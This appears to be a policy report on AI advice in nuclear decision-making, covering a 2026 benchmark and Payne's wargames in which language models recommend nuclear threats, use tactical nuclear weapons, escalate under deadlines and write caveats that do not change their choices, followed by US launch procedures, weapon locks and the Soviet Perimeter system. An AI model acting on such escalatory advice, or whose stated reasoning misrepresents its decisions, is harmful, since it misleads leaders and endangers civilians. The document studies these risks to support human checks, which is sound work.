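If the sources are right, the case supports a narrow version of Shanahan's argument. People trusted a report that looked like any other and did not override their own judgment in favour of a machine, so leaders' self-confidence would not have helped. But the capture was incomplete, since closer scrutiny exposed the error before anyone boarded the ship. The case does not show that a whole leadership could lose its independent sources.

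### What the models recommend

AI advice would be more dangerous if the models favoured nuclear weapons. The fullest evidence comes from *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), published in August by researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, and the company Scale AI. Two experts in international relations wrote its 151 scenarios. Of these, 76 concern escalation in a crisis or conflict, and 25 each concern arms control, stopping another state's nuclear programme (non-proliferation), and whether to pursue nuclear weapons (proliferation).

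The scenarios leave the countries blank, so the researchers could put different states in the decision-maker's role. By varying the states and adding sentences that raised the pressure, they turned the 151 scenarios into 9,514 prompts. They gave every prompt five times to each of eight models, shuffling the order of the answer options each time, and collected about 380,000 responses. Four models came from US companies (Claude, Gemini, GPT and Llama) and four from Chinese companies (DeepSeek, ERNIE, GLM and Qwen).

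In the escalation scenarios, each model advised a nuclear-armed state and had five options: no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. The share of answers that chose a nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, and nearly all of these were threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, and Claude never did. Gemini was also the most likely to advise no escalation, at 58%, so calling it hawkish or dovish would be misleading.

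Human advisers sometimes recommend nuclear threats too, but Jensen and colleagues did not collect human answers to the same questions, so their results do not show whether 8% or 23% is too high. The researchers do worry that tools that suggest nuclear threats this readily could help make them seem normal.

Restraint in a crisis did not carry over to arms control. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, yet it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven. GLM and Gemini declined about 70% of the time. When asked whether a state should pursue its own nuclear weapons, all eight models answered no at least 99% of the time. An agency that tested a model only on crises would learn little about how it might advise treaty negotiators.

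The models often changed their answers when the researchers repeated the same prompt. All five runs agreed on only 43% of escalation prompts:

| Model | All five runs agreed | Some runs nuclear, others not |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
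| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| All models | 43% | 24% |

The 43% rate of agreement across all five runs understates how consistent the answers were. A model that gave its preferred answer 85% of the time would give it in all five runs only about 44% of the time (0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44). At least four of the five runs agreed on 67% of the prompts.

The last column is more troubling, because it counts the prompts on which the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in 20% of runs on a particular prompt, and three staff officers each ask it once. The chance that at least one gets that recommendation is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 49%. That officer will see one well-argued answer and no sign that the model usually gives a different one. For DeepSeek, 78% of nuclear answers came from prompts with mixed results.

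However, a consistent model is not necessarily cautious. Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models in a crisis and also recommended nuclear use most often.

### Country, framing and the limits of multiple choice

Changing the country had a bigger effect than changing the wording. The models chose a nuclear option 31% of the time on average when North Korea was the decision-maker, compared with 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States, the lowest of the nine countries. France ranked with Russia, and China came just below Britain, so the countries did not split neatly into Western and non-Western. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often for North Korea, while Claude chose them more often for France and Pakistan than for North Korea.

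Some of this may be good analysis. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and in a sample the researchers read closely, a quarter of the answers advising China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. But the scenarios were identical except for the country, and the benchmark cannot distinguish knowledge of a state's doctrine from a stereotype about its leaders. This matters if planners use a model to play the adversary in an exercise, because a model that made too many nuclear threats as North Korea would lead them to expect a nuclear threat from the real North Korea.

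To test framing, the researchers added sentences saying that the situation endangered the state's survival and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. This increased the share of nuclear answers by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT and 4.1 for GLM. The change was not statistically significant for the other five models. When the added text mentioned a tactical strike instead, only DeepSeek's answers changed significantly, by 5.4 points. These effects are modest, but a frightened staff officer could easily type such a sentence without meaning to influence the answer.

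The multiple-choice format leaves out much of what a good adviser would say, although it makes answers easy to count and resembles the short list of options that planners give leaders. The models could not suggest consulting allies, sending a private signal or getting more information, and the last of these is often the best response to an uncertain warning. Jensen and colleagues tested the effect of this limit by rerunning 17 of the prompts with "None of the above" as an extra choice. The models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers and 14 of 24 arms control answers. In all 14, they proposed cooperation with conditions. The high rates of refusal on arms control therefore partly reflect a question that allowed only yes or no.

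All the prompts were in English, and the results apply only to the model versions tested. Developers have since released newer ones, which may answer differently.

### Payne's crisis games

In a real crisis the other side responds, and benchmark questions that end with the model's answer don't test this. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) of King's College London had models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers against each other. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, with 329 turns in all. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself.

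In each turn, the model first assessed the situation and its opponent, then predicted the opponent's next move, and finally chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to full strategic nuclear war, and the models were given descriptions of them but not the scores Payne used to rank them. Occasionally the simulator replaced a chosen action with a more escalatory one to represent an accident, and only the side that had the accident knew it was one.

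In 20 of the 21 games at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use on or near a battlefield. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, the university's announcement, describes the 95% only as threats of nuclear strikes, which understates the result. The table gives the share of games in which each model reached a given level:

| Model | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Threat of strategic strikes or higher | Full strategic war |
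|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

These percentages come from only 14 appearances per model, counting both sides when a model played itself, so each appearance accounts for about seven percentage points. The last column represents one strategic war for Gemini and two for GPT-5.2.

Both of GPT-5.2's wars resulted from simulated accidents. It had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and the simulator raised both to the maximum. Some of Payne's footnotes describe the wars as deliberate choices, contradicting his main text. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, adds that both games ended at once, so the side that had the accident could not explain it. In a real crisis, a hotline exists for this purpose.

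No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes, and often escalated instead.

The most important result for a leader with little time is that GPT-5.2 escalated more in games with a deadline. Without one, it was so restrained that it lost all four of its games against other models and crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in only 17% of its appearances. With a deadline, it crossed the threshold in every appearance and won six out of eight games. Payne suggests that its training had created a preference for restraint that the prospect of certain defeat could override. But he acknowledges that the deadlines appeared only in particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

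### Prompts or dispositions?

Critics doubt that such games reveal much about the models themselves. *AI goes nuclear* (2026) cites Edward Geist, a senior policy researcher at the RAND Corporation, who thinks the structure of Payne's simulator strongly encourages escalation. The article also wrongly claims that the models went further than their own reasoning intended in 86% of scenarios. The 86% figure is the share of games in which the simulator introduced at least one accident.

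The transcripts give Geist's objection some support. In one game Claude justified bold action by citing the scenario's instructions that the opportunity might not come again and that it must press its advantage. Payne's instructions also described one of the leaders as unpredictable, and Gemini repeatedly cited this reputation as a reason for acting unpredictably. The way a model plays an assigned role does not necessarily show what it would advise a real government to do.

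War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes a game with a much calmer result, set in a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue. The designers had read earlier studies and expected escalation. Instead, the players found a way out of the crisis in both rounds where they set their own agendas, even after the designers gave Red extra tactical nuclear weapons. The first round did include nuclear demonstrations. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* argues that abstract games between models offer limited insight into real escalation, and favors concrete scenarios that draw on military doctrine and exercises with people.

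GPT-5.2 took part in both the benchmark and Payne's games, which allows a rough comparison. In the benchmark, it recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers. Payne's deadline games lasted about 11 turns on average. At a rate of 2% per turn, GPT-5.2 would have used nuclear weapons at least once in about 20% of games of that length (1 − 0.98¹¹). It did so in all eight. The calculation is crude because turns in a game are not independent and a losing side grows more desperate, but a gap this large suggests that the setting matters a great deal.

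Prompts do not explain all the variation in advice. Jensen and colleagues gave all eight models the same prompts, and 27 of the 28 possible pairs of models still differed significantly in escalation. The advice depends on both the model and the setting, so a test of one combination is a poor guide to another. To learn how an advisory tool will behave, a procurement office has to test the complete product, with its instructions, documents and data connections.

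Earlier wargames used much older models, so they are now mainly of historical interest. According to Jensen and colleagues, Rivera and co-authors (2024) found that most models escalated suddenly and without a reliable pattern in games between invented nations, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and co-authors (2024) compared models with national-security experts in a US-China crisis game without nuclear options, and found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts. This comparison is still valuable because neither the 2026 benchmark nor Payne's games compare models with people.

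### Automation bias and the minutes available

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, reports an experiment on how readily people act on advice. The participants, 9,000 adults in nine countries, had to identify aircraft with advice from either a human or an AI system. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly too distrustful of it. People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task also affected how people responded to the advice.

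The participants were members of the public, and their answers had no real consequences. Trained warning officers might do better. But a national leader could easily belong to the group that knows a little about AI, having used a chatbot and found it impressive without learning how it fails.

People can also be slow to act on a correction. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter jet that it had identified as a Houthi anti-ship missile, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*, which draws on the Navy's investigation, reports that someone in the strike group's command centre noticed a friendly track where there was supposed to be a missile, and then a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the watch gave no order to cease fire for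 almost five minutes. Confusion is enough to explain the delay, without automation bias. But in the worst nuclear scenarios, five minutes may be most of the time a leader has.

Time pressure may make a model's advice more aggressive, as Payne's results suggest, and may also worsen automation bias, as Shanahan expects. If both are true, the advice gets worse just as the person receiving it becomes less able to question it. Both claims need better evidence, because Payne's scenarios varied the story along with the deadline, and Shanahan offers an argument rather than an experiment.

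The value of a human check depends on how much time the checker has, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a tool makes 100 recommendations and 5 are wrong. With half an hour for each, an officer catches 4 of the 5 and rejects 1 good recommendation, leaving 2 errors. With three minutes for each, the officer catches only 1 of the 5 and rejects 4 good recommendations, leaving 8 errors, compared with 5 if the tool had been used alone.

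This does not justify removing the officer, because wrongly accepting a recommendation to strike has worse consequences than wrongly rejecting one. After a wrong rejection, the country can still retaliate later if enough of its forces survive, but a leader who wrongly accepts cannot recall the missiles. Designers should accept many wrong rejections to prevent one wrong acceptance, which is a reason to make waiting the default and require more evidence for any other choice.

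### What design can do

Better design can make bad advice easier to notice. The measures below are based on the failures described above, and most still need direct trials with people who do these jobs.

Access to the raw evidence has the best support, because closer scrutiny stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship. Each claim in a briefing should link to the report or sensor reading behind it, and anything a model inferred should be marked. The mark must stay attached when someone copies the claim into another document, since the standard report format hid the chatbot's part in the ship case. A leader with ten minutes will not read the underlying reports, so checking the few most important claims must be someone else's job. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes how the military missed a note saying that one target was a school. Shanahan told the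 Los Angeles Times that a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

To show uncertainty, a tool could run the same question many times and report the spread of answers. A leader would learn much more from "Wait: 14 runs, conventional threat: 4, nuclear threat: 2" than from a single recommendation. Disagreement between runs could be a useful clue, as disagreement between the command posts' displays was in 1980. Agreement would be weaker evidence, because a model can repeat the same mistake every time. The tool should also repeat the question without any mention of a deadline or a threat to national survival, and flag the result if the advice changes.

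An AI model's written caveats are poor evidence of careful judgment. In one of Payne's games, Claude wrote that it might be giving too little weight to the risks of escalation, then threatened strategic nuclear strikes on the same turn. Gemini wrote that an opponent's empty threats might conceal preparations for a real strike, but still predicted that the opponent would hold back. Neither caveat had a visible effect on the model's decision.

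A second model could provide a dissenting analysis, because the benchmark suggests that models from different developers would often disagree in a crisis. This would help with questions of judgment, such as whether a threat is wise, but would do little to catch factual errors, since two models given the same mistaken report about a ship's cargo will probably both repeat the error. A human team with its own sources is a better check on the facts. Its dissent should reach the leader alongside the main recommendation, because a warning that arrives ten minutes later may be useless.

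The most useful experiment would test the people and the software together. Jensen and colleagues call for such studies, including open-ended conversations over several turns. Officers who hold the relevant posts would work through simulated crises with the actual tool, under realistic time limits, while the organisers planted errors in some of its advice. A control group would work without the tool. The organisers would count how often each group accepted a false claim, rejected a true one or asked for more information, and measure how long each took. If officers with the tool decided faster but caught fewer of the planted errors, its speed would be a reason not to use it in real crises.

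## Launch orders, locks and the people who hold them

The people who carry out a nuclear launch order do not see the briefing that led to it. They receive a short coded message and must check whether it is genuine. The US procedure is very good at this, but no step in it tests whether the warning was accurate, whether the president's advisers (or their software) got the facts right, or whether the decision was wise.

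### From the president to the crew

The president carries a card, nicknamed the biscuit and often called "the nuclear codes", that proves the president's identity but cannot arm or launch anything. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, a study based partly on interviews with former officials, describes it as a plastic card with a random code that a machine at the National Security Agency generates daily. President Clinton reportedly lost his for months, and hospital staff threw Reagan's away with his clothes after the 1981 assassination attempt. A lost card mostly threatens the "always" half of the always/never rule, because a president without one may struggle to give a valid order.

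The emergency action message that carries the order to the crews is reportedly about 150 characters long. It contains the chosen strike plan, the launch time, authentication codes, and the codes that unlock the missiles and warheads. The Pentagon's command centre could send it within a minute. Crews then open a locked safe, take out a sealed authenticator card and compare its codes with those in the message.

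Five two-officer crews control each squadron of 50 land-based missiles. To vote for a launch, a crew enters the plan number, unlocks the missiles and turns its keys at the set time. Two votes launch the missiles, so a single rogue crew cannot launch them. Blocking a launch would take at least one refusal in each of four crews. On a submarine, the captain and executive officer open a safe to get a firing key, and the launch reportedly needs four people.

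| Check | Error it catches | Error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| President's identification code | An impostor gives the order | The real president is misinformed or irrational |
| Authentication codes in the message | Someone forges an order | A genuine order rests on a false warning |
| Two officers in each crew | One officer misreads the message or acts alone | Both collude or make the same mistake |
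| Two votes from five crews | One crew goes rogue | All the crews receive the same unwise order |
| Unlocking codes from outside | A crew has the weapons but no order | Someone with access to the codes misuses them |

The crews cannot catch what the checks miss. An officer in an underground bunker cannot know why the president gave the order or whether an attack is under way, and military law presumes that orders arriving through the proper channels are legal. Knight-Boyle concludes that only the senior officers at the command centre and the head of Strategic Command would know enough to object to an unlawful order, and they would have to object before the message went out.

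### How the military came to accept locks

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. The first PALs were a response to worries about Europe. By the early 1960s the United States had nuclear weapons in several NATO countries, some of them on allied aircraft ready to take off. OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*, a repost of a National Security Archive document collection, says a congressional committee asked whether the country had legally "lost possession" of those bombs. One official who reviewed papers on the subject also felt that American troops in the field would use the weapons without waiting for the president. In August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, President Kennedy asked for urgent measures to tighten control, OpEdNews reports.

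Engineers at Sandia, a US weapons laboratory, had already been working on locks, and they showed Congress a prototype that spring. When Kennedy asked what could be done quickly, his science adviser Jerome Wiesner could therefore give him prices and dates. The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) contains both Wiesner's memorandum and Kennedy's directive. Wiesner listed four possible aims for a lock, each harder to achieve than the one before:

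1. stopping a single deranged person
2. meeting the legal and political requirements for US control
3. preventing American or allied forces from using the weapons without authority in a crisis or a battle
4. making a stolen weapon useless to whoever seized it

Wiesner thought the available locks would probably stop a deranged individual and would deter unauthorised use by troops. Fully protecting a seized weapon would require a mechanism that destroyed it if anyone tried to bypass the lock, and no such mechanism existed yet. He estimated the cost of five programmes. The smallest covered only Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey and allied aircraft on alert. Kennedy chose the largest, which covered every weapon sent to NATO commands for both US and allied forces. Wiesner expected it to cost about $23 million and to be finished by August 1964. The National Security Council's *Assignment of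 Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) records that the government gave the project the highest national priority in March 1963.

Many officers disliked the idea because they did not want to lose their independence and feared that a lock might jam or that the code might not arrive in a war. Wiesner replied that the equipment was too simple to make the weapons less reliable, and that any level of command could hold the codes. Even the American officer guarding the weapon could have them, which would leave it as ready for use as before, though the lock would then restrain almost nobody. This concession let Kennedy install the locks without first settling who would hold the codes, and later presidents could move the codes to higher levels of command.

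That may have happened with the Minuteman missiles in the United States. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said that Strategic Air Command set their codes to eight zeros so that crews would always have them, and that the launch checklist told crews to confirm the zeros until 1977. The Air Force told Congress that a code of eight zeros had never been used to enable a Minuteman missile. That denial is narrow, because Blair's claim was about how the codes were set, not about a launch. His account remains unresolved.

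Elsewhere the locks spread slowly. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger found that some short-range weapons still had none. Submarines came last, and according to Knight-Boyle, the Pentagon finished fitting them in 1997 with a device that stops a crew from launching without a code from outside the submarine.

Kennedy probably got locks onto nuclear weapons in Europe as much through bargaining as through engineering. The military benefited because locks made it politically easier to keep weapons spread across allied territory. The project also had a working prototype, a budget, a named agency to do the work and a president who demanded a schedule. Submarine commanders had much less to gain from locks, and more reason to fear losing contact with whoever held the code.

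### One in a billion, one in a million

Locks guard against deliberate misuse, but a nuclear weapon also has to survive a plane crash without exploding. Before the late 1950s, crews kept the nuclear material separate from the rest of the bomb until shortly before use. Newer designs sealed it inside, so safety came to depend on switches. *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, a paper by the Sandia engineer Weaver, describes how these could fail. In January 1961 a B-52 broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two bombs fell out. The accident damaged or activated three of the four safety mechanisms on one of them. A single low-voltage switch prevented a detonation, and investigators knew of other flights on which shorted wires or human error had left such a switch in the armed position.

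In 1968 Carl Walske, the defense secretary's assistant for atomic energy, set numerical limits. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of its official handbook, still lists essentially the same ones:

- **Normal conditions:** before the weapon receives its enabling and arming signals, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed 1 in a billion over the weapon's lifetime.
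- **Accidents:** before it receives the enabling signals, the chance must not exceed 1 in a million per accident or exposure to abnormal conditions.
- **One-point safety:** if the conventional explosive goes off at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT must not exceed 1 in a million.

The United States has nearly 4,000 nuclear weapons in its stockpile. If each one barely met the first limit, the chance that any of them would ever detonate prematurely in normal conditions would be about 4 in a million.

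Nobody can confirm such numbers by waiting for accidents. Sandia's engineers realised they could learn very little about the next accident from a few dozen crashes and fires, so they started burning and crushing components. Circuit boards melted and formed new connections, and wires from opposite sides of a warhead touched. The engineers displayed the results in what they called the "burned board room" and brought in managers and Pentagon officials to see them.

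The redesign that followed encloses the parts needed for detonation in a barrier that keeps out electrical energy. Strong links are the only gates through the barrier. Each opens only when it receives a specific, complex pattern of long and short pulses, which lightning or a short circuit is extremely unlikely to produce, and it locks shut if the pattern is wrong. Modern designs use two strong links. One needs a signal that a person must enter and that the weapon does not store. The other needs evidence that the weapon is following the path it would take in use, such as a missile's flight.

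A hot enough fire will eventually destroy any barrier, so engineers add a weak link. This is a part that the weapon needs to detonate, and it fails at a much lower temperature than the strong links. The weapon therefore stops working before the fire breaches the barrier.

Engineers reach the limit of 1 in a million by multiplying failure rates. If each of two safety subsystems fails in 1 accident in 1,000, and they fail independently, both fail in 1 accident in 1,000,000. As with the warning sensors, the calculation holds only if the failures are independent. If just 1% of each subsystem's failures have a cause that disables both, then shared causes alone make both fail in about 1 accident in 100,000, which is ten times the limit.

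The military was slow to pay for the new design. Weaver reports that only half of the stockpile had it by 1990, more than two decades after engineers recommended it. One reason was that an added safety device is one more part that could fail in wartime. Another was that no weapon had ever gone off by accident, so the old designs seemed good enough.

No comparable calculation exists for human judgment. An engineer can heat a hundred switches and measure when each one fails, but cannot run a hundred real nuclear crises to see how often a president or duty officer makes the wrong decision. Human errors are also much less independent than switch failures. Two launch officers have had the same training, read the same message and know what their commander expects, so multiplying their individual error rates would greatly underestimate the chance that both are wrong. A Department of Defense safety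 manual reflects this difference by applying numerical criteria to premature detonation but requiring only that procedures "minimize exposure" of weapons to accident conditions.

### Screening people

The Pentagon tries to make up for this by choosing people carefully and never leaving anyone alone with a weapon. Its Personnel Reliability Program starts with a security investigation, a medical evaluation, a check of personnel records and qualifications, and an interview in which candidates can disclose problems. A certifying official then decides whether the candidate is reliable. Supervisors keep reviewing those who are certified, and anyone who no longer meets the standard loses their nuclear duties.

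Under the two-person rule, at least two certified people must be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon. Both must understand the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. Hays describes a related safeguard, split knowledge, in which nobody has enough information to complete a critical step alone.

The programme has had serious lapses. In January 2014 the Air Force disclosed that dozens of missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had cheated on proficiency tests or had known about the cheating, which it had discovered by accident during a drug investigation. All of these officers had passed the screening, and the two-person rule did not help because colleagues were cheating together. The case shows that screening individuals can miss a problem that a whole unit shares. It is not evidence that any of the officers would have launched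 a missile without an order, and the codes would still have prevented such a launch.

### Harold Hering's question

In late 1973, when Richard Nixon was president, Major Harold Hering was training as a missile officer at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. He asked how he could know that a launch order had come "from a sane president". The Air Force removed him from the course and later moved to discharge him. At a hearing, it argued that a launch officer did not need to know whether an order was lawful. Hering replied that he did need to know, because he was a human being. He lost and left the Air Force in 1975.

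Accounts differ on whether Hering would have turned the key. General Russell Dougherty said that Hering had always attached conditions. Hering insisted that he would have obeyed and had only wanted to know what checks existed higher up.

The Air Force had a reasonable point that launch officers have no information about the president's state of mind, and that a deterrent would not be very credible if it depended on each of them judging it. But that is a reason to have a check somewhere else, and Hering was right to ask where it was.

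The Congressional Research Service, which advises US lawmakers, says that under the formal rules the president needs nobody's agreement to order a nuclear launch, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Nuclear Command and Control* notes that the military's legal manual generally lets them assume an order is lawful unless it is "patently illegal".

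In practice, senior officers would probably slow down an unexpected order. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that he would have asked what was going on and why the president was calling about nuclear weapons. In 1974 Schlesinger told officers to check with him or the secretary of state if Nixon ordered a launch, and General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, gave similar instructions near the end of Donald Trump's first term. Neither man had the authority to block an order, and these improvised checks depended on who held the job.

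A president who behaves erratically during a war is a more realistic worry than one who starts a war on a whim. A former Joint Staff official told Knight-Boyle that a strike that killed 7 million Russian civilians might count as legally proportionate if the president could show that it would save 170 million Americans. That argument could easily rest on an estimate from a computer model, and officers would have little time to examine it.

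### Should a second person have to agree?

Other countries have made different choices, at least on paper. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* (2017) describes these arrangements, some of which may have changed since:

- **Britain:** the prime minister gives the order, but defence officials who consider it wrongful can appeal to the monarch.
- **Russia:** the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff all have access to the codes. It is unclear whether all three must take part.
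- **India:** a council authorises nuclear use.
- **Pakistan:** a council must reach consensus.

Wellerstein (2019) is less hopeful, writing in *NC3 Decision Making* that the authority appears to lie with a single head of state in practically every nuclear-armed state. Both descriptions may be accurate, since a council can exist in law and still defer to its chair. No one has yet tested an appeal to the British monarch in a nuclear crisis.

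The US president has not always held sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons. Because communications were slow and warning was poor, President Eisenhower allowed some commanders to use them if the country was attacked and they could not reach him. In 1961, Kennedy's national security adviser warned that a subordinate commander could start a nuclear war on his own. Later presidents took the authority back, and the last known delegation ended in 1992. Sole authority was partly a solution to the risk of a commander starting a war without the president. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?* observes that past reforms were meant to prevent unauthorised launches, while current proposals are meant to prevent an unwise first strike.

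The case for a second official is that the military does not trust any one person with a warhead, and a president is as capable of misjudgment as a launch officer. The Union of Concerned Scientists adds that only a few scenarios require an immediate decision, so there would usually be time to involve others.

Knight-Boyle raises several objections. The second official might be dead or out of reach, or might disagree with the president while missiles were on their way. Giving an unelected official a veto over the commander-in-chief may be unconstitutional. If the official is the defence secretary, the president has picked the person meant to act as a check. Wellerstein mentions that an enemy might also hope to prevent retaliation by killing one of the people who must consent to it.

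These objections are strong when an attack is under way and much weaker when it is not. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman, two national security experts, have proposed requiring the defence secretary to certify that an order is valid and the attorney general to certify that it is legal, except "under conditions of enemy attack". Knight-Boyle replies that officials could argue about whether the exception applied. That is a real drawback, but an argument before a first strike is not obviously bad, and officers could treat a warning confirmed by both kinds of sensor as enough for the exception to apply. Presidential appointees are a weak check on the president, though Schlesinger, who tried to act as one, was also an appointee.

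A second official who reads the same mistaken briefing as the president will probably agree with it, so the second official should have separate staff and direct access to the sensor data.

### What AI could change

AI has least to offer at the authentication step, because ordinary software or a person with a card can check exactly whether a code matches. A model that estimated an order was "98% likely to be genuine" would be worse than that check. Congress seems to agree, since the defence act for fiscal year 2025 states, according to Hays, that AI should not compromise the validation of communications from command authorities.

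AI threatens the conversations around a launch order more than the order itself. An imitation of the president's voice should fail without the code on the president's card. But a convincing imitation of an adviser could introduce a false claim into an emergency conference, and no card code authenticates what advisers tell the president. Officers could reduce the risk by authenticating every participant and calling back on a separate line before relying on a surprising claim.

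AI might also flag a properly coded order that looked unusual, such as one that arrived when no conference had taken place. The alert should go to people at the command centre, who can ask questions. Software that could block the message might stop a valid order by mistake, and it would have a veto over the president's orders that nobody had approved.

Choosing routes for messages is a more promising use of AI, because the network is complicated. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that it has 250 separate ground, air and space systems. The software does not need to read or change a message to route it, so designers should make sure that it can't. Its routes should also supplement the existing ones, not replace them. Sending an order over several links at once, as is done now, is wasteful, but it works even if nobody knows which links have survived.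 A program that picked the single best route would lose that advantage, and one wrong choice could stop a recall order from reaching bombers already in the air.

Personnel vetting is where AI could do the most harm while appearing to work well. Suppose 10,000 people hold nuclear posts and 10 of them are dangerous (the numbers are invented). A model that catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags only 1% of the others will produce about 100 false alarms, so only about 1 in 12 of the people it flags will be dangerous. That might be acceptable if a flag led to a quiet conversation. But if it led to automatic suspension, people would learn to hide drinking, debt or depression from the doctors and supervisors who might have helped, and the vetting programme depends on people disclosing these problems.

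A model that flags unusual individuals would also have been poorly suited to detecting the cheating at Malmstrom, because cheating had become common there. Comparing units with one another, or giving surprise tests with new questions, would have been more likely to expose it.

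## Automatic retaliation: the Soviet Perimeter system and proposals like it

Launch codes are useless if an attack kills everyone who can send them. The United States once prepared for this by delegating launch authority to some commanders. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, better known as Dead Hand, to get a launch order to its surviving missiles even if its leaders were dead.

Perimeter's command rockets carry radio transmitters instead of warheads and, in flight, broadcast launch codes to the remaining missiles. Varfolomei Korobushin, a retired general who had been responsible for the Soviet rocket forces' control systems, described the rockets in an interview published in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995). He said their silos could withstand pressures of 240 kilograms per square centimetre, against a little over 100 for ordinary missile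 silos. According to *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993), US intelligence tracked a test of the system on 13 November 1984 that looked at first like a routine firing of two missiles 40 minutes apart.

### The conditions for a launch

Valery Yarynich, who helped build Perimeter, explained it to the journalist Nicholas Thompson. In his account, as reported in ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* and by Thompson himself, it worked in four steps:

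1. Senior officials switch the system on in a crisis. Otherwise it stays off.
2. Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. If they find one, the system tests its link to the leadership. If the link works and no further explosions follow for some time, probably between 15 minutes and an hour, the system shuts down and leaves the decision to the leaders.
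4. If the link is dead, authority to launch passes to officers in a deep bunker, who can then fire the command rockets.

In this version, people decide at the beginning and at the end, and the machine determines only who has the authority. But the officers in the bunker would know little more than that there had been a nuclear explosion and that they had lost contact with Moscow. They might not know who was responsible, or whether it was a general attack or a single weapon that had also cut the link.

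Hines asked Korobushin whether an earthquake could trigger the system, and Korobushin answered only that it was not on. Keeping the system off is a good safeguard in ordinary times, but it doesn't help in a crisis, when leaders would have turned it on.

### How automatic was it?

Former officials agree that the command rockets existed. They disagree about whether sensors could fire them without a person.

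| Witness | Position | Account of the automatic trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Korobushin (1992) | Former deputy chief of staff, rocket forces | It was in place, and nobody needed to push a button |
| Andrian Danilevich (1992) | Former strategy adviser, General Staff | The military considered it, found it too dangerous and dropped it |
| Vitalii Kataev (1993) | Former Communist Party official for the defence industry | It was working by the early 1980s, but leaders had to unblock it first |
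| Viktor Surikov (1993) | Missile engineer | He and his staff designed it, but the military never built it |
| Yarynich (2009) | Helped build Perimeter | Officers in a bunker made the final decision |

*Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya 2009) presents conflicting testimony about whether a fully automatic trigger existed and does not resolve the conflict. Korobushin and Kataev both said it did, but their accounts are less independent than they appear, because Korobushin was interviewed in Kataev's office and Kataev joined in. Surikov, by contrast, was describing the failure of his own design. He told Hines and colleagues that Marshal Sergei Akhromeev had rejected it on Korobushin's advice, although Korobushin had said nine months before Surikov's interview that it existed.

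Blair wrote in 1993 that Perimeter could launch thousands of warheads automatically. The Independent reported that other specialists thought this unlikely but not impossible, and Blair later called the system semi-automatic. Perimeter most probably had automatic sensors but left the final decision to a human. That conclusion depends on the memories of a few people, and some of their interviews survive only as notes.

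Some writers say that Perimeter monitors military radio traffic or can tell whether people in command posts are still alive, but no reliable evidence supports this. There is also no good evidence that it uses modern AI. The commander of Russia's rocket forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in operation.

### Why a dead hand might calm a crisis

Korobushin's figures show the time pressure on Soviet leaders. Satellites could detect American missiles about 30 minutes before impact, but the military did not treat an attack as confirmed until radar had tracked the missiles, with about 14 minutes left. The order took 13 seconds to reach the launch sites, so leaders had more than ten minutes to decide.

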